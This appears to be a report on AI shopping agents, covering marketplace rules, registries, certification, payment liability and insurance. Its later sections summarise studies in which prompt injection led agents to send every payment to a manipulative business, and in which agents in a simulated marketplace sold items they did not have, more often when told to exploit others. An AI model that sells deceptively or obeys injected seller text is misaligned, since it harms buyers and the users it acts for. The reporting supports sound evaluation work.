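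Amazon's restaurant comparison also applies to Amazon. In January 2026, CNBC reported complaints from small retailers that Amazon had offered their products through Buy For Me without asking first. Amazon let them opt out, which is less than the prior agreement it asks of Meta.

### What marketplaces' terms say about agents

The largest marketplaces have mostly banned agents that buy without permission, though they define the banned conduct differently.

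| Terms | Rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, for customers | No data mining, robots or similar tools. Amazon treats shopping by an unauthorised agent as a violation | Agents that Amazon authorises |
| Amazon, for sellers, from March 2026 | Agents must identify themselves as automated and stop when Amazon asks | None needed, since agents may otherwise operate |
| eBay, from February 2026 | No "buy-for-me" agents, bots driven by language models, or ordering without human review | Prior permission from eBay |
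| Shopify, notice added to its merchants' sites in July 2025 | No "buy-for-me" agents or other automated process that completes payment without a final review | A person reviews the order before payment |

The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent* quotes the ban on robots in Amazon's customer terms. That wording targets data gathering, and a court may have to decide whether it covers a browser that buys one cartridge for one customer.

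Shopify's rule is the easiest for independent developers to follow, because any agent can comply by asking its user to confirm the order. But it rules out overnight purchases like the runner's, even with a signed mandate. Shopify put the notice in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors that an agent can ignore. It has since worked with Google on the Universal Commerce Protocol, which gives agents an official way to buy. Under eBay's rule, eBay decides whether an agent may buy, regardless of the customer's permission.

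Amazon's rule for sellers shows that a marketplace can require agents to identify themselves without approving each one first. The same rule would be reasonable for shoppers' agents, as long as Amazon had to give a reason when it told one to stop.

### Web Environment Integrity

Opponents of gatekeeping have seen a similar proposal before. In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a way for websites to check the device and software behind a visit. It would have worked like this:

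1. A website asks the visitor's browser for a token.
2. The browser asks an attester, such as the company behind the operating system, to assess the device.
3. The attester signs a token containing its verdict, tied to that request so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere.
4. The website checks the signature and decides how to treat the visitor.

The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots and fake accounts without tracking people. Websites that can't do this tend to use more CAPTCHAs and compulsory logins. But an attester has no obvious way to vouch for a browser that someone compiled at home or for an unusual operating system. If banks and shops had required tokens, they would have shut out people who used such software and had done nothing wrong. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal, as did the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers.

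The engineers had foreseen the danger and considered a "holdback", in which browsers would withhold the token from a randomly chosen share of visits. With a holdback of 5%, a shop that blocked everyone without a token would lose one in twenty of its ordinary customers, so it would have a strong reason not to. Critics doubted that the holdback would last, since websites would press for its removal. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower tool for media embedded in Android apps.

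Unlike Web Environment Integrity, a registry of agents identifies a company and doesn't inspect anyone's device, but it could become compulsory in the same way. While many legitimate agents are unregistered, shops would lose too much business by insisting on registration, and this protects independent developers much as the holdback would have. Once nearly all paying agents are registered, a shop loses little by blocking the rest. Whether merchants followed Mastercard's advice to keep serving agents on people's own devices would then depend on their goodwill.

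The idea of verifying who or what is using a browser has also returned. In September 2026 Chrome began testing a cryptographic way to show that a browser session belongs to a human (Rijo, 2026, *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim*). If websites required this proof, Comet's users could be shut out whatever the courts decided about access.

### A right to delegate, with conditions

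Some supporters of user choice accept certification if it limits the platform's power to refuse agents. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose that an account holder have the right to let software use her account. She must be able to withdraw the permission, the software must act in her name, and it may do only what she could do herself. The right doesn't cover evading CAPTCHAs or other security controls.

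Their economic model has three parties: the user, the agent's developer and the platform. Each invests before knowing how the gains will be divided. The developer, for example, adapts its agent to one marketplace, and that work is worth little anywhere else. The parties can't write a contract that covers every future change, so they bargain after investing. The platform can then threaten to block the agent unless it gets a larger share. A developer who expects this invests less, which economists call the hold-up problem.

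Suppose, for example, that a shopping agent can create $90 million of value if all three parties cooperate, and that adapting it to the marketplace costs the developer $32 million. The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. If the platform can block the agent, no value is created unless all three take part, so each receives $30 million. The developer would lose $2 million, so it doesn't build the agent.

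Suppose users have a right to delegate, and they and the developer could create $60 million without the platform's help. Averaged over the six possible orders, the users and the developer each receive $40 million and the platform receives $10 million, so the developer goes ahead. Suppose also that the agent causes $20 million of harm to other people, which the developer could prevent by spending $5 million on safety. The developer doesn't bear the harm, so it has no reason to spend the money.

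Under what the paper calls Certified Delegation, the platform must admit any agent that meets a verifiable risk standard and may refuse any that doesn't. The developer now spends the $5 million to gain access.

| Who decides | Developer receives | Developer spends | Result | Total value after costs and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | $30m | $32m if it builds | Not built | $0 |
| User | $40m | $32m | Built, with $20m of harm | $38m |
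| User, if the agent is certified | $40m | $37m | Built, without the harm | $53m |

Certification gives the best result in this example partly because it costs little. If safety work and certification cost $10 million, the developer would have to spend $42 million to receive $40 million, so it would give up. A demanding standard can therefore exclude small developers as effectively as a platform's veto.

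The platform may also need an incentive to invest. Suppose a safe checkout for agents would cost it $15 million and raise the total from $60 million to $90 million. With a veto, the platform would receive $30 million, which covers the cost if the agent exists. Without the veto, it would receive only $10 million and wouldn't build the checkout, although the checkout would add twice what it costs. The users and the developer would then split $60 million, and the developer's $30 million wouldn't cover its investment either. A fee from certified agents could pay for the checkout, but the hold-up problem would return if the platform could set any fee.

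Zhang and Xu think different platforms need different rules. They see a stronger case for delegation in shopping, where agents save people time on searching, than in messaging, where an agent reads what other people have written. Their simulations use assumed values and don't estimate the effects of any real dispute. The proposal also depends on an assessor who can measure an agent's risk well enough to decide which agents to admit. Still, it rightly requires a marketplace that wants to keep out a certified agent to show that the agent is dangerous. Competition with the marketplace's own agent wouldn't be a valid reason to exclude it.

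### Open registries and the problem of many identities

Other supporters of open access want a registry that nobody can close to newcomers. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for such registries on Ethereum, a public blockchain, which is a shared database that no single company controls. Marco De Rossi, Davide Crapis, Jordan Ellis and Erik Reppel proposed it in August 2025. It has three parts:

- The identity registry gives each agent a token linked to a file that describes the agent and how to contact it. Anyone who pays the network's fee can register.
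- The reputation registry stores feedback from the agent's clients.
- The validation registry stores the results of checks on the agent's work. A validator might repeat the task, for example, or check a hardware attestation.

Some validators would put down a deposit that they lose if they report a false result. A separate system could require deposits from agents too. ERC-8004 leaves the deposit amounts and penalties to such systems.

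A home developer could register an agent in minutes without a company or anyone's approval, but a fraudster could do the same as often as he liked. Suppose he registers a shopping agent and opens 50 other accounts to praise it, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The standard bars an agent's owner from reviewing it, but the software checks only account addresses and can't detect that one man controls all 51. Requiring proof of purchase with each review doesn't help much, because he can pay himself. The proposal acknowledges the risk and requires anyone who requests a summary of the feedback to specify which reviewers to count. A shop then needs a list of trustworthy reviewers, and whoever compiles it becomes a gatekeeper.

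A fraudster can also easily escape a bad reputation by registering a new identity, or by buying one with good reviews, since the owner of an identity token can sell it.

Deposits make extra identities more expensive, but perhaps not by much. If each of the 50 reviewing accounts needs a $20 deposit, the fraudster must lock up $1,000. He gets it back if nobody catches him, and at 5% annual interest, tying it up for a month costs him about $4.

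To deter fraud, a deposit on the shopping agent itself would have to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of losing the deposit. If the agent could sell worthless shoes to 100 people at $110 each before anyone complained, the fraudster would gain $11,000, so with a 50% chance of a penalty the deposit would have to exceed $22,000. That is more than the $20,000 certificate in the earlier example, and a hobbyist who wants to buy filter cartridges would have to deposit the same amount.

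Small transactions are a better use for an open registry. A shop could let any new identity spend up to $60 and raise the limit as orders go through without a dispute. An honest newcomer could buy a cartridge on the first day, while a fraudster who abandoned an identity would have to start again at $60. A fraudster could still register 100 identities and place 100 small orders, so the shop would also need to check whether many new agents are sending orders to the same address or paying from the same account.

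## How much assurance each permission should require, and who pays for errors

A shop that lets an unknown agent spend $60, and raises the limit as orders go through, is already tying permission to evidence. The four views differ on how far to take this. Supporters of graded evidence want stronger proof for riskier permissions, while supporters of transaction limits think a low enough cap makes most of that proof unnecessary. Both have to decide what to require for a $60 purchase or a $60,000 wire, which depends heavily on who loses the money if the agent makes a mistake.

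### From browsing to delegation

A platform could put its requirements in one table. The entries below are illustrative and not any company's policy. They use the assurance levels of the Agent Reliability Profile, which are based on the operator's word (Level 1), the operator's own tests (Level 2) and an independent assessor's tests (Level 3).

| Permission | Risk tier | Minimum assurance | Limit in every case |
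|---|---|---|---|
| Browse and compare prices | Low | None | Number of page requests |
| Fill a basket for a person to approve | Low | Level 1 | No access to payment details |
| Buy goods the customer can return | Medium | Level 1 up to $60, Level 2 above that | Signed mandate with a total budget |
| Make a payment that nobody can reverse | High | Level 3 | Approved payees and a maximum amount |
| Delegate to other agents | At least that of the riskiest delegate | Level 3, with the group tested together | One budget for the whole group |

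The shared budget in the last row matters because delegation can multiply a limit. If an agent with $60 to spend hires three others and gives each a $60 mandate, the four can spend $240 between them.

Supporters of registries would add a column for registration to this table. Supporters of user choice would object to setting any requirement for an agent whose user approves the basket. Supporters of limits would delete most of the assurance column, which is reasonable for small amounts, even in the row for irreversible payments. An agent that can send at most $60 to a listed payee can't do much harm, even if little is known about it. Requiring Level 3 makes more sense when the maximum is $60,000.

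Business purchases may be the easiest place to start. According to Daly, Governor Waller said in his September 2026 speech that these purchases often recur and follow rules such as approved suppliers and budget limits. A company therefore already has most of what it needs for the last column. But Waller warned that business payments are usually larger than consumers' and need robust controls and monitoring.

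### How ARC scores a shopping agent

The risk tiers in the table are rough judgements. In July 2026, Liu, Saxena and Asthana of the Responsible AI Institute proposed a more systematic way to assign them, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*.

An organisation using ARC scores its agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions:

- autonomy
- decision scope, or how much of the organisation its decisions affect
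- temporal coupling, or whether one action sets off others
- action authority
- system reach
- blast radius, or how many people a failure could harm
- persistence, or how long it remembers things
- reversibility
- control over other agents
- data sensitivity
- aggregation risk, or the harm that could come from combining data
- data egress paths, or the ways data can leave.

The typical commerce agent in the paper scores 2 on autonomy, persistence and data sensitivity and 1 on everything else. Its total is 15 and its average is 1.25, which puts it in Tier 2, medium risk. A single score of 3 would raise it to Tier 3, and so would full autonomy, where the user can only watch. Tier 2 calls for controls such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds third-party validation and perhaps board approval.

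The total and average scores have very little effect on an agent's tier. Any score of 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, and any score of 2 puts it in at least Tier 2. An average of 1.5 also triggers Tier 2, but the average can't reach 1.5 unless some score is already above 1. In practice, an organisation could assign the tier from its agent's highest score alone.

The commerce agent's score for action authority looks wrong. The paper gives it a 1, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory", but it also describes commerce agents as able to execute financial actions. Under the rubric, full authority to execute transactions scores a 3. Correcting this score alone would raise the total to 17 and move the agent to Tier 3. The score for system reach also seems too low, because an agent that buys from outside shops uses third-party systems, which score a 3 as well.

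Read literally, ARC puts the agent buying a $60 water filter cartridge in the high-risk tier and recommends third-party validation, which seems excessive. None of the twelve dimensions measures how much money the agent can spend, so an agent with a $60 limit can get the same scores as one with a $60,000 limit. The paper's examples also put a decision-support tool that reads regulated data in Tier 3, above the commerce agent, although the tool only advises a person. A hospital's privacy officer might agree with that order, but it would be of little use to a payment company.

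Liu and colleagues describe their scores as illustrative and acknowledge that users may score the same agent differently. They call Tier 2 "arguably the lowest risk level" for any customer-facing transaction agent. ARC is a good checklist of questions about an agent, but a platform would need to add the amount at stake before using it to set permissions.

### Europe's fraud-rate thresholds

European payments law already grants a permission on the strength of a measured record. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) normally requires strong customer authentication for an online payment. The customer has to prove her identity in two independent ways, for example with a password and a code sent to her phone. A payment provider may skip this step for a payment that looks low-risk, but only if the provider's own fraud rate is low enough. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389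 sets these thresholds for cards:

| Largest payment without strong authentication | Highest permitted fraud rate | Fraud rate times payment |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents |

The last column, which isn't in the regulation, shows that as payments get larger, the permitted fraud rate falls enough to keep the average loss at about 15 cents or less.

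To calculate its rate, the provider divides the value of its fraudulent online card payments by the value of all its online card payments over a quarter. If the rate stays above the threshold for two quarters in a row, the provider loses the exemption. It gets the exemption back after one quarter at or below the threshold. The provider must also check each payment as it happens for signs such as unusual spending or an infected device.

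These thresholds still apply. In November 2025 EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that would replace much of PSD2 after a transition period. New technical standards will follow and could change the thresholds.

The exemption is useful to agents because an agent can't supply its owner's fingerprint while the owner is asleep. The owner could authenticate in advance, but the regulation requires the authentication to match a specific amount and payee. The runner who signed a mandate for shoes before going to bed approved a maximum price and two possible shops, so his approval probably wouldn't count. If the shoes cost €110, his agent could use the exemption only through a provider with a fraud rate of 0.06% or less. For a €60 cartridge, the provider's fraud rate could be as high as 0.13%.

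The European rule falls short as a model for agents in two ways. It counts fraud but not mistakes, so an agent that bought the wrong cartridge every time would not affect the fraud rate. The rate is also calculated for each payment provider, not each agent. Suppose a provider handles €1 billion a quarter with 0.05% fraud and takes on an agent that handles €1 million with 2% fraud. The provider's rate rises only to about 0.052%, and it keeps its exemption for payments up to €250. A version for agents would need a separate rate for each agent or operator.

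Even so, the principle is good. The provider earns the permission through its results with real payments and loses it automatically when those results get worse.

### How many clean trials are enough?

A platform without a legal threshold can work out its own. If it earns m on a successful transaction and loses L on a failed one, it breaks even at a failure rate of

p = m / (m + L)

A merchant that earns $2 on a $100 sale and loses $100 on a failure breaks even when about 2% of sales fail. A payment processor that earns 30 cents on the same sale, and would bear the same loss, breaks even at a failure rate of about 0.3%.

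Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how many trials are needed to show that an agent's failure rate is below such a rate. An agent with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

| Who bears the loss | Earns | Loses | Break-even failure rate | Clean trials needed |
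|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant, if the customer returns the goods | $2 | $8 | 20% | 14 |
| Merchant, if it loses the whole sale | $2 | $100 | 2% | 150 |
| Processor | $0.30 | $100 | 0.3% | 1,000 |

A tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show a rate of 0.01%, the strictest of the European thresholds. The comparison is rough because the European rate is calculated by value, not by number of transactions.

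The merchant needs about ten times as much evidence when it loses the whole sale as when it can take the goods back and lose only $8 on postage and handling. Making a purchase refundable can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed.

These are minimum figures. At a 2% failure rate the merchant earns nothing on average. To keep half its profit, it would need a rate of about 1%, which takes 300 clean trials to show. If the processor's agent fails once, the tester needs about 1,600 trials in total to show the same 0.3%. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real purchases, and clean trials with honest shops are weak evidence of how the agent responds to an attacker.

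Real purchases can provide part of the evidence. If a shop lets an agent make 1,000 purchases capped at $60 each and 2% of them fail completely, the shop loses at most $1,200 and learns the failure rate fairly precisely. But the count starts again when the operator significantly changes the model. An operator that released a new model every month would have to run 1,000 trials a day to reach 30,000 before the next release.

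### The cost of refusing good agents

A strict requirement also turns away agents that would have done nothing wrong. Suppose a merchant receives 1,000 orders from agents with no credentials, and five of them would fail. The failures would cost $500, but the other 995 orders would earn $1,990, so refusing all of them leaves the merchant $1,490 worse off. If 30 would fail, refusing saves $3,000 and gives up $1,940, so the merchant is right to refuse.

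A false decline can cost more than the profit on one order. If one in ten wrongly refused customers never comes back, and each would have brought in another $40 of profit, the average false decline costs $6. This raises the merchant's break-even rate from 2% to about 5.7%, so the merchant should now accept the batch with 30 failures.

The merchant and the processor can therefore disagree about an agent even with the same evidence. At a failure rate of 1%, whichever of them bore the losses would see a different result: the merchant would make an average of 98 cents per order, while the processor would lose about 70 cents. So the processor will want stricter entry rules or a contract that makes someone else cover the losses.

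Card-issuing banks have also reached different answers. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that shop with a customer's card number, but agents are already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS. The payments company Stripe completes agents' purchases with a single-use virtual card. Merchants complain that this card is treated as a commercial card, which costs them more to accept. An extra fee of 1% of the price would take half of the merchant's $2.

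### What US bank supervisors ask for

US supervisors have set no failure rate for agents. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should develop, test and monitor their quantitative models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

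SR 26-2's exclusion of AI agents has limited effect, because the guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. Under the footnote, banks should also let their own risk management determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents remain subject to the general expectations for banks. It also notes that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of agentic AI. A commentary in American Banker complains that bankers are left to sort out many of their concerns themselves. A bank must control its payment agent, but SR 26-2 doesn't specify whether 150 clean trials or 30,000 would be enough.

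Federal agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance, but other officials have begun to address it. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A week later, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The Comptroller's office now has a framework for examining banks' use of AI, including in payments. OCC (2026) gives illustrative risk tiers for agents, but these are not a test that an agent could pass or fail.

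### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

The break-even rate depends on L, the amount a company loses from a failure. A company that can pass the whole loss to the customer has little financial reason to ask for evidence. webindia123 reports that Waller named liability for incorrect purchases as one of the main obstacles to agentic commerce.

An AI agent can't pay for its errors, and under existing US law it can't be held legally responsible for them, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out. The loss has to fall on the customer, the merchant, a payment company or the company behind the agent. Payment law mostly divides losses by whether the customer authorised the payment, which can be hard to determine when an agent made it.

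| What happened | US credit card | US debit card | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the payment details and uses them | Customer pays at most $50 | Customer pays at most $50 if she reports a lost card within two business days of noticing, and more if she waits | Bank refunds the customer, who may have to pay up to €50 |
| The agent spends more than the customer allowed | Depends on whether the agent appeared to have authority | Customer probably pays | Depends on whether the customer consented to that payment |
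| The agent buys the wrong item within its limits | Customer pays, unless the merchant sent something other than what the agent ordered | Customer pays, with fewer grounds for a dispute | Customer pays, but can usually return goods within 14 days |

Visa and Mastercard also have zero-liability policies, which often spare customers the $50 after a theft.

The hardest case is an agent that exceeds its limits. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, the US rule for debit cards and bank transfers, a customer who gives her card to a relative or co-worker is liable even for spending beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as such a person. If it does, a customer whose agent spent $600 despite a $60 limit could owe the full amount. She would have a better argument against liability if a prompt injection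 caused the overspending, because the commentary treats a card obtained through fraud differently from one the customer handed over.

Aaron Painter says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks in practice treat an agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility once she has authorised it to act. Painter runs Nametag, which sells identity checks, so he has a reason to stress the danger. But his advice to give the agent a separate account with a small balance is sensible, because access to the main account can expose far more money than the purchase needs.

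In November 2026, an enforcement lawyer in New York proposed instead that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). This would put the cost on the company best able to reduce the failure rate. It would also require a reliable record of the instructions, which a signed mandate can supply. But a hobbyist who runs open-source software at home has no such provider and would probably bear the loss alone.

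European customers start with more protection. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment, and a log showing that someone used her card or account isn't necessarily enough. She also pays nothing for an unauthorised payment if her bank didn't require strong authentication, unless she acted fraudulently. So a European bank that exempts agents' payments from that requirement accepts more of the risk. If it does require strong authentication and the customer gave her password to an agent, the bank might argue that she was grossly negligent and therefore liable for the whole loss.

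The right to return goods within 14 days may help European customers more than any of these rules, because it covers an agent's honest mistakes. The customer doesn't have to give a reason, though she may have to pay the postage. Exceptions include goods made to order and hotel bookings for fixed dates.

### What merchants did about 3-D Secure

Merchants have faced a similar choice. When a thief uses a stolen card number online, card-network rules usually make the merchant bear the loss. If the issuer authenticates the buyer through 3-D Secure, the loss usually moves to the issuer, which payment companies call the liability shift.

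The extra step also drives some customers away. Suppose a shop makes $10 on each $100 order and loses $100 to fraud on 0.5% of orders, an average of 50 cents per order. If 3-D Secure makes 5% of customers give up, the lost sales also cost 50 cents per order, so the shop gains nothing by using it. Many US merchants decided the step wasn't worth the lost sales, or used it only for suspicious orders. European merchants had less choice once strong authentication became compulsory. Newer versions of 3-D Secure reduce the problem by letting the issuer approve many payments using data about the order and the device, without asking the customer anything.

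Certificates for agents will probably spread in the same way. If a certificate moved fraud losses to the issuer, it would be worth up to 50 cents an order to this shop, even if it didn't help predict the agent's behavior. The shop would also have less reason to watch for fraud, even though it can see what is in the basket and the issuer usually can't.

Before skipping 3-D Secure for verified agents, as Mastercard advises, merchants would therefore want to ask their payment processor whether the issuer will still bear the fraud loss. Either way, the liability shift wouldn't cover an agent's mistakes, because a purchase isn't fraud if the customer really did send the agent and it ordered the wrong cartridge.

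### American Express's promise to cover mistakes

American Express has offered to cover mistakes as well as fraud, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. Kiplinger's article calls American Express the only card company with such an offer. But American Express' *The next generation of commerce* says that cardholders will get the protection "in the future" and that full terms will follow.

The outline terms apply to credit cards that American Express issues in the United States. The agent must be registered and must send American Express a purchase intent that the cardholder has authenticated. If the agent then buys something that departs from that intent, the cardholder first tries to return the item. American Express would cover the full price and other reasonable charges resulting from the error.

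Under the terms, claims may fail if the intent is subjective, such as a request for the "best" or a "really nice" product. A woman who asked for a cartridge that fits a particular filter and received another model would have a good claim. The runner whose $115 shoes fell apart within a month probably wouldn't, because the agent bought a pair that met all his limits. The protection covers roughly the errors that can be described in a mandate. It combines a registry with a signed record of intent and, on the published terms, requires no test of how well the agent shops.

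American Express has also started with a cautious agent. In its first integration, ChatGPT Wallet, the agent prepares the order and the cardholder confirms every purchase, according to Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*. A cardholder who approves the final basket will catch some mistakes and will find it harder to argue that the ones she missed weren't what she wanted.

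### Insurance

Businesses that rely on agents can't assume their existing insurance covers them. The commentary in American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage for AI. The report also found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though such lawsuits were rare in 2021. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

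Some insurers sell AI-specific cover instead. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, which sells policies through the Lloyd's of London market, launched cover that can pay out when a system performs worse than it did in its initial assessment. AIUC sells insurance to companies whose agents it certifies. These policies mainly protect businesses that build or use AI, so a shopper whose agent buys the wrong cartridge would benefit only indirectly.

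An insurer still needs to know how often the agent fails. Suppose the insurer bases its price on the highest failure rate that the tests can't rule out. After 1,000 trials without a failure, that rate is 0.3%, so cover for a $100 loss would cost 30 cents per purchase before the insurer's expenses. That is all the processor earns on the sale. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the cost would fall to 1 cent.

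The extra trials would cost $29,000 at $1 each. Running them would save $290,000 a year for a company whose agent makes a million purchases a year. It would save only $29 for a hobbyist whose agent makes 100 purchases, who would do better to set a low spending limit and buy items that can be returned.

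## Whether a verified or certified agent behaves well

Few platforms will ever see 30,000 clean trials of a stranger's agent. They are more likely to see a credential, and may mistake it for evidence of good behaviour. Browser makers once gave special treatment to websites whose owners had proved their legal identity, but later stopped.

### Extended validation certificates

An ordinary website certificate confirms that its holder controls a web address. From 2007, companies could also buy an extended validation (EV) certificate. The seller checked that the company legally existed and that the applicant could act for it. Browsers then showed the company's name beside the address, usually in green.

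Collin Jackson and colleagues (2007) asked 27 people to sort 12 websites into real and fraudulent ones. The EV display didn't help participants spot the two most effective kinds of fake. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson et al., 2019) describes a far larger experiment in which Google removed the display for some Chrome users. Most measures of those users' behaviour didn't change. In the paper's surveys, none of 14 variations on how browsers show a site's name and address significantly improved people's understanding of who ran a login page. Chrome and Firefox dropped the EV display in autumn 2019.

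These studies are weak evidence against credentials for agents because they measured whether people notice a name, whereas a merchant's server can check a signature every time.

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and bought an EV certificate for it. His company was separate from the well-known payments company Stripe. He spent $177 and less than an hour of his time. Everything on the certificate was true, but a fraudster could have obtained one the same way.

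A 2019 Georgia Tech study, funded by the certificate seller Sectigo, found that sites with EV certificates were almost never linked to online crime. But criminals had little reason to buy an EV certificate when a free certificate produced the same padlock in the browser. If shops had refused to deal with sites that lacked one, more criminals would have followed Carroll's example. Likewise, enrolled agents may look safe today because dishonest operators can still reach most shops without enrolling.

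### Honest agents that take the first offer

An agent can also serve its user badly even when no one is dishonest. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which agents both buy and sell (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). They ran it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. An order had value only if it included everything the customer wanted, and the agent's instructions were to find the cheapest such order.

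Every model favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 with the contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. If the woman's agent behaved like this, it might buy a water filter cartridge from a shop charging $58 because that shop replied a second before one charging $40. Her $60 mandate would permit the purchase, and the agent's signature would be valid.

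When the agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers also varied how a business described itself. One description was honest, and the others used invented awards, invented customers, scare stories about rivals, or a weaker or stronger prompt injection. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time. A certificate for resisting manipulation would have been accurate for Sonnet 4.5, but a customer could easily have taken it to mean that the agent shopped well.

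### Results with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Microsoft market with late-2026 models, but several studies from this year test parts of it.

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels and repeated each choice with the options swapped. Five small models picked whichever hotel came first 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 took some account of the options. Severe bias towards the first option listed therefore seems to be mostly a problem of weak models. The stronger models in Microsoft's market also ignored list order, so the *PriceBench* results don't show whether newer models still accept the first offer to arrive.

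Kireyev also found that models differ greatly in what they buy. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Models from one developer differed too. For one extra point in a hotel's review score, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107, its Mini version $222 and its Nano version $500. An operator that switched from GPT-5.4 to Nano to save money could change what its customers spend without changing the agent's name, key or registry entry.

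Sellers' claims also still influence agents. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two closely matched products and added a sentence to one, such as a claim that it was a best-seller. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the variations they tested each led the model to choose the product at least 95% of the time. But the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones. A certifier that counted only how often a claim worked would miss this difference. Some such claims are true and useful, so paying a little more isn't always a mistake. The study's main model, GPT-4o, is old, but *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that popularity claims reduced shopping accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5% across all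 the models it covers.

Any test of this kind will become outdated because sellers also use agents. In the simulated markets of *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rewrote their product descriptions in 82% to 100% of their turns. An agent that passes a test may therefore face very different product pages a few months later.

### The same agent with different instructions

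How an agent treats other people depends partly on its user. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace with 100 agents. After 30 simulated days, they made many copies of the market and ran each for another week. In each copy, one of five models controlled the same 20 agents. In some copies, those agents received ordinary instructions; in others, they were also given sales targets and deadlines; and in others, they were told to exploit other traders.

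With ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals were sales that went through even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. With instructions to exploit others, the share was 33.4% overall and 55.5% for GPT-5.4. The agents' average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from selling things they never had. Deadlines alone led all five models to try more often to promise one item to several buyers.

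A registry entry would be the same in all these cases, because the operator and the software are the same. Tests under ordinary instructions wouldn't reveal how the agent behaves for a dishonest customer either. A marketplace could ask certifiers to test whether an agent refuses to cheat when its user tells it to. It would also want to know about the 15.4% of deals that went wrong without any such instruction.

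### How often prompt injection works now

Developers have begun to publish how often prompt injection attacks succeed against their models, and the best models have quickly become more resistant. In February 2026, Anthropic released figures for its model Claude Opus 4.6. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reports. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

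The system card for the later Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Because both rates come from the same test, they are better evidence of progress than a comparison with the February results.

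OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attackers typed into the chat and higher ones when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. A shopping agent mostly faces the second kind of attack, because it reads text that sellers and reviewers write.

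Opus 5's clean record across 129 browser scenarios is impressive, but by the rule of three it is still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 2.3%. The result is also specific to Anthropic's own software. A startup that puts the same model into its own shopping app may lack some of the safeguards.

### Why a clean test may not hold against an attacker

An ordinary test estimates how often an agent fails on cases like those in the test. An attacker searches for a case that works, rather than picking one at random, and then uses it on everybody.

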